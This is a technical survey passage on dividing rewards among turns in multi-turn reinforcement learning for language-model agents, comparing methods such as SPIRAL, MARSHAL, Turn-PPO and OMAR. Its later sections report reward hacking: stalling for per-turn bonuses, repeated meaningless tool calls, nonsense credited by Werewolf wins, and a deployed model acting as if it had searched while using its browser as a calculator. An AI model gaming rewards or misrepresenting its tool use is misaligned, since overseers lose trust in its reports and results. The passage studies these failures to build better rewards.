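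In one case, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, assuming that the user wanted lower-case text without common words. The other asked what the user needed. A helpfulness judge preferred the code. A reward for task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the clarifying question contained no solution. Scoring the replies by looking two or three turns ahead favoured the question by a wide margin, and the conversation that followed it ended in code that passed every test.

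Wu and colleagues compared training rewards for document editing, using three that scored only the immediate reply and versions that looked one, two or three turns ahead. Models trained with the look-ahead versions also did better on similarity to the target document, length and engagement. One of the immediate rewards had the same components as the full score, so the difference came from simulating future turns.

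This reward is close to the ideal potential, but Wu and colleagues reward a reply with the estimate itself, not with the change since the previous turn. For some of their models, they rank alternative replies to the same transcript and train on the better and worse ones. Subtracting the transcript's potential from every alternative's reward would not change that ranking, so using the estimate itself loses nothing here. But an algorithm that added up the estimates over a conversation would count the same expected success again at every turn.

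The variant that performed best on mathematics reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for a model that was only instructed to ask questions. On coding, its pass rate was 13%, compared with 11% for the instructed model. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and users took 10.4% less time. The study did not include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it is stronger evidence for the whole method than for the decision to look ahead.

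The training also made the model worse at handling clear questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it correctly gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear questions, down from 90%.

### What training over many turns improves

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that a model can get better at whole tasks without getting better at individual decisions. They trained models to act over several turns in coding, tool use, database queries and a grid puzzle, with a reward only at the end. These models dealt with programs instead of conversation partners, which made it possible to score some individual steps reliably. In the puzzle, a calculation gave the exact value of each action. In the coding task, tests scored the code after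 each turn.

Zhu and colleagues put the original and the trained model in the same states and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of coding states and 42.8% of puzzle states. When they inserted a mistake just before the decision, the trained model acted better in 67.3% of coding states and 65.7% of puzzle states. It finished the coding task in 38.5% of these cases, against 22.9% for the original model.

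During training on the coding task, the reward for complete episodes rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. A designer who watched only the step scores would have concluded that training was making the model worse.

The improvement also depended on having enough turns. With all ten turns of the coding task, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the original model. With about a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved only 29.2%, compared with 34.0% for the original. A model that relies on recovering from its mistakes does badly when it has too few turns to do so, and in a negotiation a careless opening may be impossible to take back.

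Rewards for individual steps reduced this weakness when they were accurate. In the puzzle, using the exact action values as rewards made the model much more reliable when turns were scarce. In the tool-use task, which like conversation has no exact action values, methods that assign credit more finely did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the reward the same and varied the number of turns allowed in training, telling the model how many remained. Their method, BudgetMix, improved average success by 7.5 percentage points when the model had a quarter of the usual turns, and it did not reduce success when the model had all of them. BudgetMix belongs to C4 in Bahrpeyma's classification, which covers methods that change something other than the task reward.

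### Information that arrives in pieces

Early turns can also damage a conversation when a user reveals a task gradually. Language models often answer before they have all the details and then build on their wrong guesses. Researchers call this "getting lost in conversation". They measure it by splitting a problem into pieces, revealing one per turn, and dividing the model's accuracy on this version by its accuracy when it receives all the pieces at once.

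Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* that rewarding only correct final answers can encourage this habit, because the model can earn a reward only by attempting an answer. They changed the task reward instead of adding a shaping term. In some training conversations, they withheld part of the problem and gave the model a reward of 1 for declining to answer. In the others, the model earned 1 for a correct final answer. Both rewards came at the end, and no judge scored the intermediate messages.

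A model with 8 billion parameters kept 75.1% of its accuracy when problems were revealed gradually, up from 62.6%, averaged over four kinds of task. It recognised 73.4% of unanswerable problems, up from 33.5%. Its accuracy on gradually revealed problems rose in all four kinds of task, so the increase in the share of accuracy it kept is not due only to worse performance on complete problems. Training the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro left that share almost unchanged, at 62.7%.

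The balance between the two rewards was delicate, as tests on a smaller model showed.

| Training conversations with missing information | Share of accuracy kept | Unanswerable problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Declining to answer is easier to learn than solving a problem. When half the conversations rewarded declining, the model began to decline problems it had enough information to solve. No potential could have corrected this, because the task reward and the mix of conversations caused it. The set-up is also simpler than a real conversation. The next piece of information arrives whatever the model writes, so the model can learn to wait but gains nothing by asking a good question.

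Li and colleagues also lengthened the conversations as the model improved. They first trained it on complete problems to set a baseline reward. They then split the problems into two pieces and added another piece each time the model's average reward reached 80% of the baseline, up to five. The smaller model completed this progression in 90 training steps. With a threshold of 100%, it needed more than 1,000 steps and kept less of its accuracy, 65.6%. With a threshold of 60%, it moved on after 40 steps, before it had learned the shorter conversations, and kept only 40.9%.

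## Dividing a final result among the turns of a dialogue

If A accepts 5 points on turn 5 of the ten-point game, the training program has to divide one result among A's three messages. The designer can add reward for the earlier messages, for instance by rewarding A whenever the gap between the proposals narrows, or leave the reward as it is and change only the advantages. A poor division of the result usually just slows learning, but a biased one can favour the wrong messages.

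Many systems divide the final result among the turns and also add small rewards for correct formatting or a judge's approval. These two practices are easy to confuse. Even a potential-based shaping term can have no effect, help the learner or change what it learns, depending on how the program credits it.

### Three ways to credit a shaping term

Suppose rewards are not discounted and the potential is zero when the game ends. Let s_k be the position in which A takes its k-th turn, and let R be A's final points. The shaping term for that turn is Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k). The program could credit the turn with any of these amounts:

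| What the program adds up | Credit for A's k-th turn |
|---|---|
| Final points and all the shaping terms in the game | R − Φ(s_1) |
| Final points and the shaping terms from this turn onward | R − Φ(s_k) |
| Final points and this turn's shaping term alone | R + Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k) |

If the program credits the whole-game total, shaping lowers the reward of every rollout from the same start by the same Φ(s_1). Group normalisation subtracts the group's average, which includes the same shift, so the shaping cancels and basic GRPO gains nothing from it. The cancellation can fail if a group mixes rollouts for A and B, because the two roles may start from different potentials.

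If the program adds up rewards from each turn onward, the credit falls by Φ(s_k). This amount depends on the position before A's message and not on the message itself. It therefore acts as a baseline, a number that a program subtracts from results to reduce noise. Its average effect on the update is zero:

Σ_a π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · Φ(s) = Φ(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0

The probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The shaping can still help if Φ(s_k) is close to the points A can expect from that position. R − Φ(s_k) is then a good estimate of the advantage, and the designer gets some of the benefit of a value function without training one.

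If the program credits each turn with only its own term, −Φ(s_k) is again a harmless baseline, but no later term cancels Φ(s_{k+1}). A therefore keeps the credit for reaching a promising position, and the policy-invariance guarantee no longer holds.

Two short rollouts show the difference. In both, A asks for 6 and B offers it 3, so the potential, still 6 minus the gap, is 3. In the first rollout, A repeats its demand and B accepts, which ends in a deal. In the second, A drops to 5, B raises its offer to 4, A insists on 5 and B lets the time run out, which ends in a breakdown.

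| Rollout and turn | A's message | Shaping term | Credit: whole game | Credit: this turn onward | Credit: this turn's term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, turn 1 | Asks for 6 | +3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Deal, turn 3 | Repeats 6 | −3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Breakdown, turn 1 | Asks for 6 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Breakdown, turn 3 | Drops to 5 | +2 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Breakdown, turn 5 | Insists on 5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

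On turn 3, A is in the same position in both rollouts. Repeating the demand led to 6 points, while conceding led to a breakdown and no points. The whole-game credits and the credits from this turn onward both preserve that difference of 6, but in the last column it shrinks to 1. If the designer doubled the potential, the last column would give the demand 0 and the concession 4.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a minimal example with two tokens and potentials of 0, 1 and 0, so the tokens' credits are +1 and −1. Giving both tokens the total credit, which is zero, changes nothing, while giving each token its own credit makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

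### How normalisation can enlarge a small term

Making a shaping term small may not make it harmless, because group normalisation can cancel the scaling. Suppose every rollout in a group ends in a breakdown, so that the final points are all zero and only the shaping terms vary. Multiplying these terms by λ also multiplies their standard deviation by λ, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The three terms in the breakdown above are +3, +2 and −5. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 3.56, so the normalised values are +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40. With λ = 0.01 the terms are +0.03, +0.02 and −0.05, and the normalised values are exactly the same.

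*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this problem in language-model agents trained with GRPO. The shaping terms cancel over an episode, but the program normalises individual step values and never uses their sum. One unusual step among many can then receive a large advantage. The maximum is 1.5 when the program pools four values and about 14 when it pools 200, and the advantages measured in training had magnitudes between 5 and 9. Groups in which every rollout fails are common early in training, when the model has the least other information to learn from.

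### One number for the whole game

SPIRAL is a self-play system that trains one model on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a simple negotiation. It gives every message a player wrote in a game the same advantage, A = R − b, where R is the player's final result and b is the running average of results for that player's role.

This produced sizeable improvements on tasks other than games. Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. After 400 training steps, the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average score to 39.7%. Models with more prior training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4.

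Without the separate averages for each role, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its average benchmark score fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The choice of baseline can therefore matter even when all of a player's turns share one advantage. The experiment did not test whether separate credit for each turn would have helped further.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept SPIRAL's games and its shared advantage but added a judge. They wanted to favour reasoning that would be useful outside games, such as listing cases and calculating expected values, over rules of thumb about particular cards. GPT-4 reads a complete rollout and scores it in two ways. The score φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is. The score ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. The new advantage is

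A_mod = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

Although ψ concerns development from turn to turn, every turn receives the same A_mod. After a loss, the formula can also penalise good reasoning more than bad. If A is −1, abstract reasoning that develops well (φ = 1, ψ = 1) receives −0.8, while reasoning tied to the game that deteriorates (φ = 0, ψ = −1) receives only −0.2. Multiplying by φ increases the reward for abstract reasoning when A is positive and the penalty when A is negative, so only the added term consistently favours the reasoning the designers want.

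Feng and colleagues trained the same base model and report clear improvements over their own run of SPIRAL, but that run scored well below the results Liu and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | SPIRAL, published result | SPIRAL, run by Feng and colleagues | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.2% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 19.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 61.6% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
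| OlympiadBench | 41.8% | 34.7% | 39.9% |

The two teams used different hardware and measured different starting scores for the same base model on some benchmarks, so the published column is not a fair baseline for STRATAGEM. Much of the apparent gain could therefore depend on the set-up. AIME also has only 30 problems, so a rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers.

Removing ψ lowered scores on eight of nine benchmarks, including a drop from 60.0% to 52.5% on AMC. The team did not separately test removing φ, but the version without ψ, which still uses φ, scored 74.6% on MATH500, compared with 71.0% for the team's run of SPIRAL. Raising the weight on ψ from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the AMC score to 47.5%.

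### Rewards from each turn onward

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, used a different credit for each turn. They add up a player's rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtract the average of all such sums for the same role:

A_k = (r_k + r_{k+1} + … + r_K) − average for the role

The order of normalising and adding up rewards matters. The version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards normalises each reward first and then adds them up. Suppose the average reward per turn in a group is 1. A player that gets 5 points on its only turn receives 5 − 1 = 4 for it, before division by the spread. If it gets the same 5 points on its third turn, the average is subtracted three times, and its first turn receives 5 − 3 = 2. Training therefore favours quick deals even though the designer has set no discount. Adding up the rewards before normalising them removes this effect.

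*SocialRL* (2026) contains a proof that seems to contradict this objection, but the proof assumes that every rollout has the same number of turns. Under that assumption, normalising first gives the ordinary policy-gradient direction when groups are large, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G for a group of G rollouts. The amount subtracted at each turn is then the same whatever the player does, whereas in games that can end early, a player's choices affect how many subtractions it receives.

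If the only reward comes at the end, MARSHAL's sum is the same on every turn, so every turn gets the same credit, as in SPIRAL. Credits differ only when players receive some reward earlier. In Mini Hanabi, a small cooperative card game, both players receive 1 for each correctly played card, so a late move earns no credit for cards played before it. Tic-tac-toe has no such rewards, so the differences between its turns come from two rewards that Yuan and colleagues added to every game: 0.05 for a correctly formatted move and up to 0.5 for a short reply. A player can earn both on every turn, so longer games give more of these rewards.

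The baseline is also crude because it is one average for all of a role's turns. The sums are usually above average early in a Hanabi game, when most of the cards are still to come, and below average late in the game. A potential equal to the number of cards the players could still expect to play would correct for this.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, the simplified poker and Mini Hanabi, then tested it on a harder variant of each game. The model trained on all three improved by 28.7% on the harder poker game and 22.9% on the harder Hanabi. Outside games, it benefited most clearly when several copies worked together. In a system where copies debate an answer, it averaged 75.96% over seven benchmarks, compared with 72.45% for the original model and 73.41% for SPIRAL. When it answered alone, it scored 62.79%, slightly below SPIRAL's 63.75%.

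The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, give mixed support to the turn-by-turn credit. Yuan and colleagues compared three models, each trained on one game, across all six games. Two-player competitive games have separate scores for moving first and second, which makes 30 comparisons in all. Replacing turn-by-turn credit with one number per game lowered 22 scores and raised 8. Some of the changes were large in both directions:

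| Trained on | Tested on | With credit by turn | With one number per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Mini Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.80 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Simplified poker, moving second | 3.42 | 28.35 |
| Simplified poker | Harder poker, moving first | 63.94 | 32.26 |
| Simplified poker | Simplified poker, moving first | 79.04 | 92.49 |

In the table, the turn-level estimator helped more often than it hurt, which is weaker than Yuan and colleagues' claim that it is essential. Removing the separate baselines for each role made little difference to the Hanabi model. Both players in Hanabi share the same reward, so this fits their explanation that the baselines matter when the two roles usually earn different amounts.

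### A prediction for each turn

A value function can divide even a single final reward. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, have it predict the return once per turn, just before the model replies. PPO's usual comparison of successive predictions, δ, then runs from turn to turn, and the whole reply shares one advantage:

A_n = δ_n + γλ A_{n+1}

Here λ controls how much later surprises count toward the credit for earlier turns. Suppose A in the ten-point game can expect 3 points before turn 3 and 4 before turn 5, and the talks then break down. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, turn 5 receives 0 − 4 = −4. Turn 3 receives +1 for improving the position, plus 0.9 × (−4), for a total of −2.6. With λ = 0.5, it would receive −1. The failure still lowers the credit for earlier turns, but by less than it lowers the credit for the turn on which the good position was lost.

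Applying PPO token by token makes γ and λ much harder to use. A factor of 0.95 per turn leaves 60% of the effect after ten turns, but the same factor per token leaves almost nothing after a few hundred tokens. Li and colleagues had to set both γ and λ to 1 in the token version. In the turn version, they found γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 to be a good and fairly stable choice.

They tested the method on WebShop, where a model finds and buys a product on a simulated website, and Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The figures below are average rewards, on a different scale for each task.

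| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Training failed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Training failed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Training failed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

For the WebShop model with reasoning, Li and colleagues tried to stabilize GRPO by no longer dividing by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for moving away from the original model, and using more varied questions in each batch, but training still failed. PPO avoided the failures in both its token-level and turn-level versions, so the value function seems to matter more for stability than the choice between tokens and turns. The turn-level version helped more in Sokoban than in WebShop. It also changed how PPO limits its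 updates, because a large shift in probability now blocks the update for a whole reply. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of better credit assignment.

Neither task is self-play, so the value function never had to keep up with a changing partner.

### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a value function that works at both levels. Its system, OMAR, trains a single model on conversations in which the model plays every participant.

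At each turn, the program prompts the model once for each participant, giving it the conversation so far and that participant's role and goal. The model writes one message per prompt, and the program adds all the messages to the shared history. Participants therefore speak at the same time, without seeing each other's messages for that turn, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. When the conversation ends, each participant receives one reward.

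They chose PPO over GRPO because the participants in one conversation affect one another's results. GRPO would normalise the participants' rewards as a group, as if they came from separate attempts at the same task, when one participant may have done well only because another did badly. SPIRAL and MARSHAL instead handle this by comparing results for the same role across many games.

OMAR then calculates advantages in two stages:

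1. At the level of turns, the program treats each message as one step and uses the value function's prediction at its last token. It places the final reward on the last turn and works backwards to give each turn an advantage.
2. At the level of tokens, it treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that message. It then works backwards again, within the message only, to give each token an advantage.

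Suppose A writes three messages, the predictions at their last tokens are 4, 2 and 3, and A ends with 5 points. With a decay of 0.9 on the advantage passed back from later turns, the last message's advantage is 5 − 3 = 2. The middle message's advantage is (3 − 2) + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the first message's is (2 − 4) + 0.9 × 2.8 = 0.52. The program then passes 2.8 to the last token of the middle message and divides it among that message's tokens. Ordinary PPO would treat the whole conversation as one long string of tokens, which makes the estimates noisier as the conversation grows.

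Jiang and colleagues used a turn decay of 0.9 and allowed each participant up to five turns. Over five turns, the first turn therefore receives 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the last turn's surprise. They do not specify whether the decay is the discount factor, which would also favour earlier success, or λ, which would only change the estimates.

When the program makes its prediction may also matter. Turn-PPO makes it before the reply, so the advantage compares the result with the prediction at that point. A prediction made at a message's last token already reflects the message, so a good message could raise the number that the program subtracts from that message's result. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the two choices, or compare their two-stage method with ordinary PPO.

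### Training on social conversations

Jiang and colleagues ran their main experiment in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations. Each has two characters with their own backgrounds, secrets and goals, such as a seller and a buyer who want different prices for a car. The researchers started with Qwen-2.5-7B and about 3,200 training situations. After each conversation, GPT-5 scored both characters on seven criteria, including whether they reached their goals, seemed believable, kept their secrets and protected the relationship. Each character's combined score was its reward.

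Because one character's gain is often the other's loss, average scores in self-play may not rise even if the model improves. The trained model was therefore tested in 100 conversations with the original model, with GPT-5-Chat scoring both. It did moderately better than the original on the criteria used in training and much better on five others, including seeking compromise, persuading and expressing empathy. In one example, a character wants fried chicken for dinner while a friend is trying to eat more healthily, and the trained model suggests chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow.

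GPT-5 supplied the reward and the closely related GPT-5-Chat supplied the evaluation, so the two may score the same kinds of writing highly. A model that learned to write in a way that earns high scores from GPT-5 would probably also score well with GPT-5-Chat, including on criteria it had never trained on. No people rated the conversations, so the results are weak evidence that the model became better at dealing with people.

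The comparison with Sotopia-RL, an earlier method for the same environment, has the same weakness. Sotopia-RL gives each message its own reward from a reward model trained beforehand, while OMAR divides a score for the complete conversation. Both methods used the same base model, and each trained model talked to the original one. Jiang and colleagues report higher scores for OMAR on all the criteria they show. But the methods also differ in whether the model trains through complete conversations, so the comparison does not show that dividing a final score works better than scoring each message.

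### When one side always wins

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-4B to play Werewolf, a game for six or nine players. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. The rest are villagers, who don't know anyone else's role, and some of them have special powers. Each round, the remaining players vote to eliminate one player. The werewolves win if the villagers no longer outnumber them, and otherwise the villagers win.

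Each player on the winning side received a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they were eliminated before the end, and each player on the losing side received 0. This encourages players to stay alive, but it can also discourage sacrifices that would help their team win. Suppose a werewolf's team has a 60% chance of winning if the werewolf protects itself and a 75% chance if it sacrifices itself. Its expected reward is 0.6 if it protects itself and 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, if it sacrifices itself. The sacrifice would have to raise the team's chance of winning above 80% to increase the werewolf's expected reward.

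With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. This is the paper's most reliable result, because the rules of the game determine who wins, not a judge. If the test again used 100 games, the rise is about two and a half times its standard error. Jiang and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the villagers.

They also found that surviving werewolves hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Surviving villagers recognised deception in 51% of interactions, compared with 34% for those eliminated earlier. These figures compare players within games, not the model before and after training, so they show which behaviour correlates with survival but not what the model learned.

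The training was prone to reward hacking. One team wins every game of Werewolf, even if both teams play badly. If all the players repeat the instructions or mix languages and the villagers happen to vote correctly, the villagers' messages still receive credit for the win. A perfect value function would predict an even chance for both sides, so the winners' messages would gain about as much as the losers' messages lost. Nonsense would then earn no systematic reward, but the reward also wouldn't discourage a bad habit that both teams share. With an inaccurate value function or a small batch, the habit can become more common by chance.

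Jiang and colleagues used three remedies:

- They first trained the model to imitate good conversations, including Werewolf games played by human experts.
- GPT-5 checked whether each message sounded natural for a player, contained some reasoning, followed the format and avoided common faults such as repeated instructions. If a message failed, the program set its turn-level reward to zero.
- They stopped training early if hacking became severe, many messages failed the checks or the model's choices became increasingly random.

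The filter stops a bad message from getting credit for a win. Taken literally, though, it also removes the penalty for bad messages in lost games. If a message fails the check and its turn has an advantage of −0.5, that advantage is replaced with zero. Setting only positive advantages to zero would avoid this. With the filter, Werewolf training no longer depends only on who wins, because GPT-5's assessment of each message also affects the update.

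Jiang and colleagues report that without these remedies, training easily failed and produced little of use. They give no results with one remedy removed at a time, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed compared with imitation or early stopping. They also observed that very small models often lost track of long conversations or copied other players' messages. They consider reward hacking a central unsolved problem even with all three remedies.

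## How learners exploit rewards given turn by turn

In the Werewolf experiment, a player could get credit for nonsense because its side happened to win. Rewards for single turns are easier to earn, because the learner can collect them whether or not its side wins. The program on the bicycle collected them by riding in a loop, and the stalling pair in the ten-point game collected them by making needless offers. Whether a reward allows such behaviour depends on how it ranks policies, which can be tested formally.

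### Which rewards are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training uses in its place. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J′(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and ρ for which

J′(ρ) > J′(π) and J(ρ) < J(π)

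Switching from π to ρ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Both inequalities are strict, so ties do not count.

If the true reward is the points at the end of the ten-point game and B's policy is fixed, undiscounted potential-based shaping gives J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s_0) for every policy π. No change of policy can then raise J while lowering J′, or the reverse, so the shaped reward passes the test.

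A flat bonus of 1 point for each of a player's own turns can lead a learner to prefer a worse deal. Suppose A and B take turns negotiating over how to split 10 points, with A going first. B will accept an even split on turn 2 but will leave A only 4 points if the talks run to turn 6. Settling early earns A 5 points plus a bonus of 1, for a total of 6. Waiting earns A 4 points plus a bonus of 3, for a total of 7. Waiting therefore raises the proxy return, which includes the bonus, by 1 but lowers the true return by 1.

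Very few proxy rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a player can choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

A proxy that is unhackable when A has to pick one plan can become hackable when A can choose randomly between plans. Suppose one plan earns A 5 points, another earns 4, and a third leads to a breakdown, which earns 0. The proxy gives 5 for any agreement and 0 for a breakdown, so it never reverses the order of two plans. But A could follow the 5-point plan nine times in ten and let the talks fail otherwise, which averages 4.5 points and a proxy score of 4.5. Switching from this mixture to the 4-point plan raises the proxy score to 5 but lowers A's points to 4.

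The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, fixed rules, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It still holds if the designer considers only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, such as all those that never choose at random. If the policies on such a list don't all behave the same way, some non-trivial, unhackable proxy ranks them differently from the true reward. Language models normally sample their replies, so the theorem is more relevant to them than the exception for finite lists.

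A hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition is met if the rewards rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may never come near those policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more permissive definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes as less strict. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward for a reference policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable if the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the untrained A averaged 3 points, a trained A that averaged 4 by stalling would not count as hacking, even though it could have averaged 5. This definition suits a designer who wants to know whether training did damage, while the definition of Skalse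 and colleagues shows whether a rule allows such damage.

### Stalling

The bonus of 1 point per offer already rewarded both players for stalling. The table shows what an even split is worth to each player if the bonus also covers the turn on which a player accepts, and what it is worth under a penalty of 1 point per turn.

| Even split accepted on | Turns taken by each player | Total with +1 per turn | Total with −1 per turn |
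|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Turn 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Turn 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

If B expects an even split on turn 6 and both players receive the bonus, A would have to offer B more than 7 points to settle on turn 2, which would leave A with less than 3. The players lose no points by waiting if they still reach a deal, but waiting leaves them only one chance to agree. With a bonus above 2.5 per turn, even a breakdown after six turns would be worth more than an even split on turn 2.

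*FrameThinker* (2025) describes a single-player case in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about long videos by requesting more frames over several turns. One experiment added 0.2 to the reward for each turn, up to 0.6. The average number of turns rose to more than three, about where the bonus stops growing, then suddenly collapsed around training step 270. After that, the model's written reasoning only repeated its next action, and it gave a random answer one turn later.

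Giving the bonus only for correct answers did not prevent this, and the collapse came even earlier, around step 170. Long failures no longer earn the bonus, but a correct answer still earns more after more turns. If a correct answer is worth 1 before the bonus, a model that is right 90% of the time after one turn averages 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which is less than the 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 averaged by a model that is right 70% of the time after three turns.

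*FrameThinker* attributes the collapse to the model learning to prolong episodes instead of reasoning. That explains the rise in turns better than the fall, because shorter episodes earned less of the bonus. The experiment is good evidence that a turn bonus lengthens episodes, but the collapse looks more like unstable training than a successful exploit.

A learner may also stall when neither extra turns nor finishing changes its reward. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained single models to answer chemistry questions with software tools, for example by looking up a compound and then its molecular weight. The questions required 3.15 tool calls on average. One version of the reward measured only the share of the required calls that the model made, ignoring extra calls and the final answer.

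After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model made an average of 18.33 tool calls per question, half of them to a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it ran out of calls before giving an answer. It still earned a high reward because it had used 98% of the required tools.

Dariani and colleagues solved this by also counting precision, the share of the model's calls that the question required. They combined it with recall, the share of the required calls that the model made:

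F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that makes 18 calls, including the 3 it needs, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is only about 0.29. With three different rewards of this type, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished. The fix is convincing, but it requires a list of the correct calls, which nobody has for a negotiation.

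Even the better reward did not measure the final answer. When Dariani and colleagues used it to train a Llama model already trained on worked examples, the F1 for tool choice rose from 94.75 to 95.93, but the share of answers that a judge marked correct fell from 69.5% to 64%. That fall was 11 of 200 questions, so chance may explain part of it, but the combined result fits the pattern that Skalse and colleagues define. A Qwen model improved on both measures.

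Longer episodes do not necessarily mean that a learner is stalling. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's software tasks, models trained with a limit of 10 tool calls solved 3% of the problems, while those trained with a limit of 40 solved 22%. The text limit also rose, so the extra calls may not explain the whole difference. A designer therefore needs to check whether success rises with episode length.

### Acts that a learner can repeat

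A player may be able to collect a bonus for a particular act repeatedly without using more turns. Suppose the designer wants the players in the ten-point game to learn about each other and gives half a point for every question about the other side's needs. Even with a limit on turns, A can ask the same question ten times in its opening message and earn 5 points, as much as it would get from an even split.

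OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which a single learner played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

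DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's circling as the result of shaping that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. Strictly, the researchers had used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect the aim, rather than adding points to a reward for finishing. Still, under potential-based shaping, a potential that rose when the boat hit a target would have had to fall when the target reappeared, so circling would have earned nothing overall.

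Agents that use tools also exploit such rewards. In another *FrameThinker* experiment, the model received 0.2 if it looked up a frame number at least once, even if its answer was wrong. It learned to look up the same moment repeatedly and ignore the result. The bonus was available only once per episode, so it alone doesn't explain the repeats. But if the training algorithm gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, the repeats receive as much credit as the first call. When requesting frames earned a bonus, the model packed several requests into a single turn. The designers eventually made the bonuses for actions depend on a correct answer and penalised identical actions.

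*Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a related problem, "tool-call hacking", in which a research agent meets the format requirements and gives correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what its tools return. A common sign is that the agent keeps making the same few calls.

This has also happened in a model the public used. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The company traced this "calculator hacking" to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later found that the behaviour was rare but still present in GPT-5.4, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns. They had predicted 1.7 before seeing the figures from real use.

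A common precaution is to cap the bonus. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 1 for success and −1 for failure, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call. The bonus is capped at a total of 1 to keep the agent from repeating meaningless calls. A successful episode therefore always earns more than a failed one (at least 1 versus at most 0), leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting.

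The cap gives less protection when success is uncertain. An agent that makes no calls and succeeds 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that makes ten calls and succeeds half the time averages 0 from its results and 1 from its calls, so it earns more reward despite failing five times as often. A smaller cap would reduce how much success an agent can give up and still earn more reward, but not to zero.

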